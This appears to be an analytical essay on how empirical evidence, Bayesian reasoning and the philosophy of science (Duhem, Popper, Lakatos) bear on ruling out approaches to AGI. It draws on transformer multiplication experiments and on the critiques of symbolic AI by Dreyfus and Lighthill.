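# Empirical evidence for ruling out specific approaches to artificial general intelligence

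## What does it mean to say that an approach cannot reach AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and solve new problems across about as wide a range as a person can. Researchers have pursued something like it since the 1950s by several methods, and they have often disagreed about which ones could achieve it. An approach is a line of research that keeps the same core method while its details change, so it can continue after any one program ends. To rule an approach out is to show that it cannot reach AGI, or that its success is so improbable that a forecaster may ignore it. The evidence needed depends on what counts as AGI and on what "cannot" means, and people who make such claims often leave both undefined.

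### What counts as AGI

The emphasis on learning goes back to the origin of the term "AGI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Legg's term became the title of a book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, which described systems that could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built.

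Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the usual reason for judging a system by its ability to learn and not just by its performance. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can make a system reach any level of skill at a task they have chosen in advance, so its skill at that task is little evidence of how it would cope with anything else. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, applies this idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than the working definition above, which doesn't specify how quickly a system must learn.

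Other definitions leave learning aside. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, one of many competing definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten abilities worth 10% each. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, with zero for long-term memory storage. Under this definition, a system could have perfect scores on nine abilities and still not be AGI, so a critic can rule out an approach by showing that it will never provide one of the ten.

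AGI can be defined so strictly that no approach could reach it. Suppose AGI had to solve every problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that this would include undecidable problems, such as telling for every possible program whether it will ever halt, which no algorithm can do. Such a definition gives no reason to prefer one approach to another, because it rules out all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, likewise reject definitions this broad as infeasible and add that people would not meet them either.

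*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) applies a lenient standard and concludes that it does. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objects that success on standard tests does not by itself amount to general intelligence. More test results may not settle this kind of disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The answer can also have financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology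 last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and an expert panel must verify the announcement.

So the same approach can count as already successful or as impossible in principle, depending on the definition of AGI, with no change in the evidence. The working definition lies between these extremes. It requires learning and breadth, but no more breadth than people have. It doesn't say exactly how wide "about as wide" is, and a claim that depends on the exact width is not worth much.

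### The approaches

Symbolic AI builds systems from explicit rules and facts that a program manipulates by logic or search. Two of its founders, Newell and Simon, stated its central hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture printed in 1976. They wrote that a "physical symbol system" has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds patterns standing for things and has processes for building and changing structures of those patterns. "Sufficient" meant that their own approach could succeed, while "necessary" extended the claim to every other approach, since it meant that any generally intelligent system would prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, though the words "on analysis" leave some room for redescribing a rival's success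 as a symbol system.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its connection strengths, also called weights or parameters, are set by training on data, and nobody writes its rules by hand. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network in which early layers may come to detect edges and later layers combine edges into faces. Every learning method of this kind has an inductive bias, which is a set of built-in preferences that make some patterns easier for it to find than others.

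The approach that people now defend or attack under the name "language models" involves much more than text prediction. Large language models are neural networks, and nearly all of them are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier parts of the text that matter most. Developers first train the model to predict text, using a very large number of examples. They then train it further by reward, strengthening outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check, as in mathematics and coding. Many models now write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers also add software that gives the model tools such as web access. For most of the past decade, the gains came largely from scaling, which means using more computation, data or parameters with much the same method. Since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI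 Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from computation at the time of use.

World models are neural networks that learn to predict how a physical situation will develop, so that a system can simulate actions before taking them. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, favour versions that predict a compact summary of the situation, because they argue that pixels carry too much random detail to be worth predicting. Like language models in their first stage of training, world models learn from unlabelled data. Language models are also neural networks, so an argument against neural networks would apply to both, but an argument against language models need not apply to world models.

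### Five claims that sound alike

Multiplying two four-digit numbers, say 2365 × 4374, is nobody's idea of general intelligence. But language models have had surprising trouble with it, and researchers have taken that trouble apart in unusual detail. Someone who says that language models cannot multiply may mean any of these:

1. This system fails: the model under test gives wrong products.
2. This class of system cannot represent the solution: no setting of the weights would give right ones.
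3. It cannot learn the solution from feasible data and computation, even if suitable weights exist.
4. It will not get there without an added ingredient.
5. Another approach will get there first.

A test can show that a system fails at a task. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers used to score systems. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can make a benchmark useless as evidence of success, which is why Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private. Failures can also mislead, because an odd question format may lower a score and a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Failure at multiplication is well documented. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter model from Meta could not multiply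 four-digit numbers. It also notes that some newer commercial models can, possibly by calling a tool. Such results apply only to the models tested and go out of date quickly.

Such failures, however many, cannot show that a class of system is unable to represent the solution, because there are always weight settings that nobody has tried. Showing that requires an impossibility result, a theorem that no system of a precisely defined class can do a precisely defined task. A single success is enough to refute the claim that a class cannot represent a solution. Bai and colleagues produced a tiny transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, that multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Their experiment does not settle whether a transformer of fixed size could multiply numbers of any length.

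The same experiment bears on learning. When Bai and colleagues trained an identical small network in the standard way, on questions and answers alone, it got less than 1% right, and a larger network with twelve layers did no better. They then looked for the reason. The thousands digit of 2365 × 4374 depends on ten products of single digits. Four of them (5×4, 6×3, 3×7 and 2×4) add up to 67, and the other six determine the carry of 7 from the columns before it. The total is 74, so the digit is 4. In training, the network soon learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later the hundreds digit. It then got stuck, because no small adjustment of its weights brought it closer to getting the other four digits right, including the thousands digit.

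This is much better evidence than a low score, because it includes a mechanism and because the larger network shows that modest scaling did not help. But it does not show that transformers cannot learn to multiply. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95% after training on the task, far above 1%. Their own successful network had the same design as the failed one, but its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the experimenters then removed a few at a time. The failure therefore applies to one training method. Showing that an approach cannot learn something requires either evidence across the training methods its supporters might reasonably try, or a proof that the learning problem is intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but the resources required grow too fast for large cases.

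Those written steps were an added ingredient, and the way to test an ingredient is to compare systems that have it with otherwise identical systems that lack it. Several ingredients work for arithmetic. Bai and colleagues also reached perfect accuracy without written steps, by training the network to predict the running sum along the way. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) adds reward. When only a tenth or a quarter of the training examples showed the working, the accuracy of the model's most likely answer was near zero after text prediction and rose to 100% after reward training. In some runs, however, randomly sampled answers were already right about as often as the examples had shown working, which suggests that reward partly brought out an existing ability. Long chains of thought help too, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through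 single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that they use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, for a single calculation. Tools can help even more. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), non-transformer networks learned to use a tool on five-digit sums and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

Here the argument usually moves from the evidence to what counts as part of the approach, such as whether a language model with a calculator is still a language model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a computer. Either answer is defensible, but choosing one after seeing the result is not. A critic could then call every addition a departure from the approach, a supporter could call every addition a detail, and neither could be proved wrong.

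Another approach could reach AGI first even if language models could also reach it. Pocket calculators, which follow rules that people wrote, gave exact products decades before large language models existed, but that doesn't show what language models can do. The evidence that one approach will get there before another is comparative: how fast each is improving, what each still lacks, and how many people and how much money are behind it. Luck also matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the argument that neural networks revived in the 2010s largely because hardware suited to them happened to be available. Much of Goldfeder and colleagues' case for world models is comparative too. They complain that the field's concentration on text prediction narrows the search, and they expect other designs to adapt faster, which could be true even if language models would reach AGI eventually.

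These claims mostly imply one another in only one direction. If a class of system cannot represent a solution, it cannot learn it, and every member of the class will fail. But the failure of every member so far does not show that the class cannot represent a solution. Each claim is also harder to establish for AGI than for multiplication, because AGI has no set of correct answers to check against and a theorem needs an exact task. Anyone who wants a proof must therefore first replace AGI with something formal, as one attempt does with a definition of human-like behaviour.

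### Why forecasters care

A forecast of when AGI will arrive includes, explicitly or implicitly, a probability that each approach can reach it. In the simplest case, let p be the probability that language models can reach AGI at all, q the chance of AGI by 2035 if they can, and r the chance by then if they cannot and another approach is needed. The chance of AGI by 2035 is then pq + (1 − p)r. With invented values of 0.6 for p, 0.7 for q and 0.15 for r, this is 48%. If a forecaster lowers p to 0.1, the chance falls to about 21%. If the forecaster rules out language models altogether, it falls to 15%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the alternatives.

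The five claims affect different parts of this sum. A proof that language models cannot represent or learn what AGI requires would reduce p to zero. A demonstration that they need an added ingredient mainly lowers q, by an amount that depends on how hard the ingredient is to find. Surveys of researchers on whether scaling alone will suffice are about the need for an added ingredient, and a "no" is compatible with a high p. One system's failure on one benchmark should usually change neither number much. If the forecaster comes to believe that another approach will reach AGI first because it is advancing faster than anyone had thought, the estimate for 2035 goes up.

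## How much does a failed attempt count against an approach?

A failed attempt lowers p, the probability that an approach can reach AGI at all, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let H be the hypothesis that the approach can reach AGI, and F the failure. Besides a starting probability for H, the forecaster needs two numbers: how likely the failure was if H is true, written P(F | H), and how likely it was if H is false, written P(F | not H). Then

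P(H | F) = P(F | H) P(H) / [P(F | H) P(H) + P(F | not H) P(not H)].

Any attempt at AGI itself will fail if the approach cannot reach AGI, so P(F | not H) is 1. The probability that the approach can reach AGI, given the failure, therefore depends only on the starting probability and on P(F | H), the chance that the attempt would fail even if the approach can reach AGI.

Suppose a forecaster gives an approach a 50% chance of working, and then a small team with slow computers and little money tries it early on and fails. If the forecaster thinks the attempt had a 95% chance of failing even if the approach works, and was certain to fail otherwise, the probability that the approach works falls only to 0.475/0.975, or 49%. If the team instead had everything it asked for, and failure was only 20% likely if the approach works, the probability falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. Knowing only that a team tried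 the approach and failed is therefore not enough to determine how much the failure counts against it.

Repeated failures add up, but slowly if each was likely even if the approach works. If an approach has a 50% chance of working, and attempts are certain to fail if it doesn't, the effect of repeated failures can be calculated. When each attempt has a 95% chance of failing even if the approach works, ten independent failures have a combined probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%, and lower the probability that the approach works to 37%. It would take 58 such failures to lower it below 5%. If each attempt had only a 20% chance of failing, two independent failures would lower it to 4%.

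Real failures are seldom independent. Suppose that, if an approach works, there is a 90% chance that the computers of the period were too slow for anyone to succeed, and a 10% chance that they were fast enough to give each project a 50% chance of success. Any single project then had a 95% chance of failing, but the chance of ten projects all failing is still just over 90%. Their failure lowers the probability that the approach works from 50% to 47%, about as much as two independent failures would. More failures on the same computers would hardly change that figure, however many there were. The same applies to one long project that meets the same obstacle throughout, so the decades the Cyc project spent writing common-sense rules by hand may not amount to decades of separate tests.

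After the well-equipped team's failure, someone who began at 90% would still be at 64%, and someone who began at 10% would be at 2%. But two people who both start at 50% can also end far apart, at 49% and 17%, if the supporter thinks the attempt was unlikely to succeed even if the approach works, and the critic thinks it would probably have succeeded. Ten failures wouldn't settle this disagreement. If both people treat the failures as independent, the supporter would be at 37% and the critic practically at zero.

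### What else could have gone wrong

P(F | H) is often high for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that an experiment in physics never tests a single hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples is F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that the vibration in polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternate dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also relied on many other assumptions, including that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could be kept if intensity depended on potential energy instead. The experiment showed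 that at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but not which one.

A failed AI project likewise refutes only the combination of the approach and its auxiliary assumptions, meaning everything else that had to be true for the project to succeed. The computer had to be powerful enough, the data had to contain what the system needed to learn, and the training method had to be able to find a good solution. The assumption about the training method is the one that failed in the multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues.

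The calculation can include these assumptions. Suppose a working approach would certainly have succeeded if computing power, data and training method were all adequate, and each independently had an 80% chance of being adequate. The chance that all three were adequate is 0.8 cubed, or 51%, so the attempt had a 49% chance of failing even if the approach works. Its failure lowers the probability that the approach works from an initial 50% to 33%. If each assumption had a 95% chance of being true instead, a working approach would have had only a 14% chance of failing, and failure would lower the probability that it works to 12%. Failure also makes the assumptions themselves less probable. In the 80% case, the probability that the computing power was adequate falls to 73%. Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, mentions that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum used Bayes'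 theorem in much the same way, to argue that background assumptions can be probable enough for a failed test to count against the theory.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Gillies uses this case to show how hard it can be to decide which hypothesis to change. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers looked for another unseen body to explain it but found none. The fault was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's later replaced.

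The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a case closer to AI. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and it was right about the shift, but the shift is so small that no telescope could detect it until 1838. The excuse that the instruments were too weak was true, but it would have sounded the same if it had been false.

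This doesn't entitle supporters to blame their computers forever. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, begins with Duhem's remark that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments" and argues that a hypothesis may be unreasonable even when nobody can show that it contradicts the evidence. If a supporter thought before the attempt that the computer was 95% likely to be adequate, its inadequacy is a poor explanation for the failure unless new evidence supports it.

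### Popper and Lakatos on explaining failure away

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. No number of observations can verify a universal law, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which a working perpetual motion machine would refute. "No system built by this approach can reach AGI" has the same form, so one success would refute it and prove the supporter's claim that some such system can. No failure can refute the supporter's claim. People can still have good reason to give up a claim that no experiment has refuted. Lakatos quotes Popper's example of the claim that some substance can turn base metals into gold, which is not falsifiable and was never verified, but which nobody believes now.

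By this standard the critic's claim is the more scientific of the two, which is rather odd, since the critic may have done nothing to test it. But Popper also required that a prediction be risky before its success could support a theory, and insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The critic's prediction of failure is risky only if the attempt might well have succeeded. The supporter can make a testable claim by predicting that a system of this kind, with a specified amount of computing power and data, will do a certain thing by a certain year. Popper complained that Marxism had once made predictions like this, and that its defenders altered the theory to fit when the predictions failed.

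Lakatos thought this was too hard on people who persist. Astronomers had good reason to keep Newton's theory despite Mercury. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories with a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. Newton's programme did this when Halley used it to calculate a comet's return. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain facts after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing.

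An AI approach fits this description fairly well. Its hard core is the shared method and the belief that it will be enough, and its protective belt is the set of assumptions about size, data and training. The fit isn't perfect, because Lakatos was judging theories about nature, and an AI approach is a way of building something. The nearest equivalent of a new fact is an ability that supporters predict before any system has it.

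Lakatos also distinguished several ways in which a defence can be ad hoc, and they apply easily to AI. Supporters may say that a failed system needed more computing power without saying how much, which predicts nothing. They may name an amount and then see the larger system fail as well. Or they may make a repair that works but is unrelated to the approach, as when engineers write a separate program for every task the system got wrong, so that little of the improvement in scores comes from the approach.

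A progressive record is encouraging, but Newton's programme was progressive for a long time and its central theory was still false. An approach could likewise deliver one promised ability after another and stop short of AGI. A poor record is not final either. In 1974 Peter Urbach, whom Lakatos encouraged and helped, argued that attempts to explain differences between groups' IQ scores by environment were a degenerating programme, compared with attempts to explain them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, a difference between groups that heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "at least a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's method, even though the method allows degenerating programmes to recover.

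### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos's, raised a more basic objection in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He argued that without a time limit, Lakatos's standard has no practical force and is a "verbal ornament", because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But any time limit is open to the argument Lakatos had used against hasty refutation, that if scientists may wait, they could wait a little longer.

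Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they admit its poor record; "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". This is a good answer for individual scientists. But Lakatos also said that journals should refuse such people's papers and foundations should refuse them money. That is advice, and it could prevent the comebacks he wanted to allow for. If Lakatos withdraws it, Feyerabend can ask what the standard is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos, co-written by one of his colleagues, still calls the matter an open problem.

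A forecaster has an easier task than a foundation because a forecaster can lower a probability gradually, without setting a deadline. Suppose that an approach, if it works, has a 10% chance of reaching AGI each year until it succeeds. Starting from even odds that it works, the probability falls to 26% after ten years without success and to 11% after twenty. Continuing does not become irrational in any particular year, but each further year without success lowers the probability. If the yearly chance is only 1%, the probability is still 45% after twenty years.

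This doesn't answer Feyerabend's objection, because someone still has to estimate the yearly chance of success, and that chance need not be constant. It could be close to zero until computers reach a certain speed and high after that, in which case the early years count for almost nothing. But the calculation does rule out changing the estimate for past years merely because they went badly. A supporter who said 10% at the beginning, and says after twenty failures that it was really 1% all along, has simply chosen to make the failures count for little. A discovery about how much computation the task requires would be a legitimate reason to revise the estimate.

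### What makes a failure informative

Popper wanted sincere attempts at refutation but, according to *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), never adequately explained what would make an attempt severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has tried to explain this. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) writes that a conjecture has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it if it were false. Mayo (2004) applies the same idea to errors. If a test would very probably have detected an error had it been present, and did not detect it, the result is a good indication that the error is absent.

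Here the conjecture is the critic's claim that the approach cannot reach AGI, and a success would refute it. A failed attempt therefore tests that claim severely only if success was likely, assuming the approach works. That probability, 1 − P(F | H), was 5% for the small early team and 80% for the well-equipped one, so only the second failure changed the forecaster's estimate much.

Mayo doesn't intend severity to measure how probable a claim is. The critic's conjecture passed a fairly severe test when the well-equipped team failed, but a forecaster who began 99% sure that the approach works would still be 95% sure afterward. Mayo (2025) discusses the dispute with Bayesians who deny that severity should matter at all, because they think only the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis is relevant. The dispute makes little practical difference for a single attempt that must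 either succeed or fail, because the probabilities of success and failure under each hypothesis add up to one, and either can be calculated from the other.

For a failure to count for much, the prediction should be on record before the result. Otherwise, supporters can too easily decide afterwards that the task was harder than it looked, or that AGI never required it. Critics who intend to dismiss a pass as memorised answers should likewise say beforehand what sort of pass they would accept.

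Supporters should also have agreed in advance that the resources were sufficient. This partly addresses Duhem's problem, because supporters know the auxiliary assumptions best and have good reason to point out a weak one. But people who are raising money have a motive to promise too much, so their failure may show only that they overpromised. A reasoned estimate of the computing power and data required, examined by other researchers, is better evidence that the resources were sufficient than supporters' confidence at launch.

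Most tests are not attempts at AGI, and for these the probability of failure if the approach cannot reach AGI, P(F | not H), can be well below 1. How much a failure counts then depends on whether the test measures the ability that critics say the approach can never provide. Suppose that it does, and that failure is 20% likely if the approach can reach AGI and 90% likely if it cannot. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability that the approach can reach AGI to 18%, and a pass raises it to 89%. If a system without the ability can often pass by other means, so that failure is only 30% likely when the approach cannot reach AGI, a failure lowers the probability only to 40% and a pass raises it only to 53%. The test then provides little evidence either way. The ability must also be one that AGI requires. Most people cannot multiply four-digit numbers in their heads, so a system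 that needs written steps to do it could still be within the human range.

Finally, somebody has to check the rival explanations for a result. Lakatos gives the example of a thread that should break under anything over one pound but holds a weight of two pounds. An experimenter can test whether a magnet in the ceiling was pulling on the weight, whether damp had strengthened the thread, or whether the scales were wrong, but can't check the further defence that this was a "superthread" and superthreads never break. In AI, researchers can check rival explanations by repeating the test with a larger system, more data, another training method or differently worded questions. Bai and colleagues did some of this for multiplication, by trying a larger network and other ways of training. A theorem, such as those about the simple early neural networks called perceptrons, doesn't depend on the speed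 of the computer, but somebody still has to check that its premises describe the systems in dispute.

Supporters can avoid informative failures by never agreeing to a test. The forecaster must then estimate P(F | H) without their help, perhaps from how often projects with similar resources have succeeded at tasks of similar difficulty. The forecaster can also use what supporters said when they were asking for funds. If they gave the project a good chance then, they can't claim after it has failed that nobody should have expected it to succeed.

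## Did decades of failure rule out symbolic AI?

Symbolic AI led the field from the late 1950s until the 1980s, and its supporters made many predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. By 1967 none of this had clearly happened. Two outsiders examined the shortfall, one shortly before Simon's deadline and one a few years after it, and both thought the problems went beyond the timetable. Enough time has passed to check which parts of their verdicts were right.

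### Dreyfus on rules and computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) gave the first verdict in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that early success had usually given way to stagnation. The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, solved some puzzles, then ran into difficulties that Newell described as mostly unsolved. In translation, five American agencies spent about $16 million in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, but programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right word.

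Dreyfus thought these failures all occurred because people process information in ways a digital computer cannot. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, because cues from all over the board influence where the player looks. People also see which features of a problem are essential, and they settle what a word means only as precisely as the situation requires. A program that had to fix the meaning of every word before interpreting a sentence would get stuck, because each word's meaning depends on the meanings of the others.

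Dreyfus therefore predicted that programs would continue to succeed at rote tasks and at problems with simple, explicit rules, such as noughts and crosses. They would have only slight success where the rules are explicit but there are too many possibilities to go through, as in chess. They would fail at everyday activities, including using ordinary language and recognising varied and distorted patterns. Progress there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) extended the argument by attacking four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind applies rules to pieces of information, that formal rules can express all knowledge, and that the world consists of facts that hold independently of context.

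Much of this was right about symbolic AI. Dreyfus (1992) recounts in *What Computers Still Can't Do* how programs meant to understand children's stories failed because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI project at MIT, had once expected a single generation to solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence, but in 1982 he called the problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". The programs that finally translated ordinary text well and recognised faces in photographs were neural networks that had learned from examples. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that time had proved "some" of Dreyfus's comments accurate. Crevier was right to say "some", because not all of them were.

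Dreyfus's claim about computers failed, because those neural networks run on digital machines. He had reasoned that a machine which handles only discrete, unambiguous symbols cannot cope with vague similarities. But a program can represent degrees of similarity as numbers, and a similarity can be vague even if the number representing it is exact. Dreyfus had used much the same evidence to try to rule out both hand-written rules and the digital computer. The failure of rule-based programs was reasonable evidence against rules, but very weak evidence against digital computers, because people had barely tried anything else on them. By 1992 Dreyfus had welcomed neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI, though he doubted that their early successes would generalise.

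### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus's 1965 remarks on chess mostly describe the programs of the time, though they are sometimes misremembered as a claim that no computer could ever play chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and Dreyfus added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to a magazine report of June 1966, summarised in *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he likewise thought that no computer could *yet* play a decent game. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. The loss delighted his critics, but it showed only that his 1965 description had gone out of date.

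Dreyfus also made an argument of principle, but this one was mistaken. To judge a position, a chess program needs some measure of whether a piece is in danger. That depends on factors such as whether another piece defends it, whether capturing it would expose the attacker's king, and who is ahead. Some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a programmer must either cut the definition of danger short, which makes for crude play, or keep refining it until the program goes into a loop. At that point, he argued, the limits of such programs would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He admitted, though, that nobody knew how complete the definition had to be for good play.

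A fairly crude definition was enough. A program doesn't need a full account of danger if it can play out the next several moves and check whether it loses the piece. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that people had largely written and tuned. Dreyfus was right that human players don't play this way, but that didn't mean a machine had to play as they do.

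Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, by the kind of method he had in mind, and the excuse that the earlier computers were too slow turned out to be correct. A forecaster in 1967 should have treated ten years of bad chess programs as weak evidence against searching with hand-written rules.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid dynamics, to examine AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), which the council published in 1973, sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or translating documents. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the building of robots, by which Lighthill meant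 any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. It was supposed to link the other two categories, and it included most attempts at general problem solving.

Lighthill found respectable but disappointing results in A and C, and worse ones in B. The programs that worked were built with a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. DENDRAL, for example, could infer the structure of a molecule from mass-spectrometer data because its builders had studied that relationship in detail. General problem-solving programs had always done poorly on actual problems.

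He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which chess illustrates. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, gives 35 × 35, or 1,225 sequences. Four moves ahead gives 1.5 million, six gives 1.8 billion, and ten gives about 2.8 quadrillion. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need a second and a half for four moves, half an hour for six, and 87 years for ten. Making the computer a thousand times faster would let it look only about two moves further in the same time.

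Lighthill was more worried about the same growth in programs that reason from stored knowledge. A thousand facts can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A million facts can form 500 billion pairs and about 167 quadrillion groups of three. If a program has to find by trial which facts combine to give a useful conclusion, it gets slower as more facts are added.

Lighthill made the same objection to the most impressive program of the day, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could converse in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table-top. He admired the work, but pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to converse slowly about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from dealing with a much wider world. Researchers spent several years on such small artificial worlds, and the successes did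 not carry over to everyday situations.

Lighthill forecast that over the next 25 years, work in A would advance by moving closer to engineering, and work in C by moving closer to psychology and neurobiology, while B withered and the field split up. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would develop highly general systems that could learn while handling a large body of knowledge, and he refused to speculate about anything later. Lighthill's forecast was much better than those of some respected scientists, who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

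But it was a forecast about dates. In the sum from the first section, it gave good reason to lower q, the chance of AGI by a certain year if the approach can reach it, and much less reason to lower p. Lighthill came closest to ruling something out when he raised the possibility that software might never reproduce the self-organising abilities of the human nervous system. Not all of his firmer claims about particular tasks held up. He thought recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

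### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford and had named the field, thought Lighthill had misunderstood its purpose. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving itself, whether by a person or a machine. He also objected that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment, when AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it.

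The chess figures illustrate McCarthy's point. If a rule of thumb picks out the five most promising moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead involves about 10 million sequences instead of 2.8 quadrillion, which takes ten seconds instead of 87 years. But the program will miss any winning move that the rule leaves out. Dreyfus had made this complaint about queen sacrifices, which usually look terrible. Alpha–beta pruning misses nothing, because it skips only lines of play that cannot affect the final choice. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to look at only about 105 million sequences, which takes less than two minutes.

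McCarthy was therefore right that the explosion does not prove that search must fail. But pruning doesn't eliminate the explosion. Even at its best, alpha–beta pruning only about doubles how far ahead a program can look in a given time. Chess also has exact rules and a clear goal, so it is fairly easy to tell a good heuristic from a bad one. Nobody had comparable heuristics for everyday knowledge. McCarthy admitted that some people had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems, and that a fully general way of representing knowledge in a computer was "not yet available". He also admitted that the inventors of general schemes for intelligence, including the General Problem Solver, had published predictions that proved wrong. He still thought that one such scheme would most likely turn out to be adequate eventually.

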